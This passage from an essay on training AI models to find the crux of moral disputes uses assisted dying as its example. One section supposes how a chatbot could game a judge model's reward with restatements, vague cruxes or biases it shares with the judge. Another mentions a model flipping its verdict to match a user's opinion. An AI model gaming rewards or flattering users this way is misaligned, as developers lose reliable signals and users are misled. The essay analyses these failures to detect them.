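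Later work has mostly turned to questions with known answers. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model to ask for missing information when a user's request is ambiguous. A simulated user replies, and the reward depends on how much the reply raises another model's confidence in the right answer, compared with the same conversation without the reply. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also rewards information gained from a simulated user. Rewarding progress towards the right answer is safer than rewarding any large change, because a misleading reply gets no reward. This approach doesn't work for assisted dying, because nobody can give the program the right answer.

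Rewarding a model for finding what a conclusion depends on doesn't require knowing whether the conclusion is right, so constructed disputes could supply the reward. The closest experiment had mixed results. Deveci and colleagues used their program's scores to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from tasks that require changing the premises or rules to get a required result, where the success rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On tasks that require analysing a fixed set of arguments, it rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. Finding a crux takes some of each skill, since one has to understand what both people believe before looking for a change in a premise that would reverse the conclusion.

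The training also carried over unevenly to problems in ordinary language. The model improved slightly on tests that state their rules and exceptions explicitly. On a test of belief revision, it almost never changed an earlier conclusion when new evidence required it, either before or after training. A model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes earns them. On one kind of problem, it earned a reward on only 1 of 2,480 training attempts, and it never solved that kind in the evaluations.

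### Earning the reward without finding the crux

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on real disputes and rewards it when a judge model predicts that both people would change sides if they changed their minds about the chatbot's proposed crux. The chatbot could earn this reward in at least three ways without being useful.

The chatbot could propose a restatement of the conclusion as the crux, which passes every flip test. The developer can reject exact restatements, but the chatbot may drift towards premises as close to the conclusion as the judge will accept.

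A vague crux can also score well, because it can look like a double crux even when the two people interpret it differently. The chatbot might say that the dispute depends on whether assisted dying respects human dignity. Ines would oppose assisted dying if it didn't, and Karl would accept it if it did, but they disagree about what dignity is. Ines thinks of it as control over one's own death, and Karl thinks of it as a worth that illness can't take away. The developer could have each of them write down separately what would make the statement true, and withhold the reward if their answers don't match. "Why" questions have a similar weakness in Pyatkin and colleagues' setup. The right motive can make almost any action look better or worse, so a model can do fairly well by asking "Why did you do it?" about everything.

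Mistakes that the chatbot and the judge share are the hardest to notice. If both were trained on many articles saying that the abortion debate depends on personhood, the chatbot will name personhood as the crux of every abortion dispute and the judge will approve. They would be wrong about Thomson and Marquis, and about the third of supporters of legal abortion who at least somewhat accept that a fetus is a person. Using a judge from another company may not help much if it was trained on the same articles.

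The developer can catch this by keeping some disputes out of training and having the actual parties do the flip themselves in those disputes. If the judge's scores keep rising while the parties' don't, the chatbot is learning to score well with the judge. Pyatkin and colleagues in effect did this when they compared Delphi's verdicts with people's.

### When the crux is a moral premise

The program finds that Ines and Karl's dispute depends on whether helping a patient to die is worse than withdrawing treatment. It would find this whichever of them was right, because flipping a premise shows what follows from it but provides no evidence for or against it.

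If the crux had been about pain, Ines and Karl could have looked for studies of hospice patients. Because it is a moral premise, they can compare cases instead. Suppose two patients with the same illness ask to die tonight. One is on a ventilator, and her doctor switches it off. The other isn't, and his doctor gives him a lethal drug. If Karl thinks the second doctor did nothing worse than the first, he should reconsider his premise. He may instead reply that the illness killed the first patient, while the doctor killed the second. That reply gives them a narrower premise, and they can test whether his view depends on it. Even if they eventually agree, flip tests can't show whether the view they share is true.

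The program changes one premise and holds everything else fixed, but a real person who dislikes the resulting conclusion can give up a different belief instead. If Ines persuaded a real Karl that the two doctors' actions were morally equal, he might decide that rule 3 was wrong, or that doctors shouldn't switch off ventilators either.

Finally, a verdict can depend on something that has no bearing on whether it is correct. The model that changed its verdict on the stolen doughnut to match the user's opinion would pass a flip test on that opinion, but the opinion doesn't make taking the doughnut any better or worse. A question that reverses Delphi's verdict likewise shows only what that verdict depends on. As Pyatkin and colleagues point out, most of the people who supplied the underlying judgements lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may think different facts matter.
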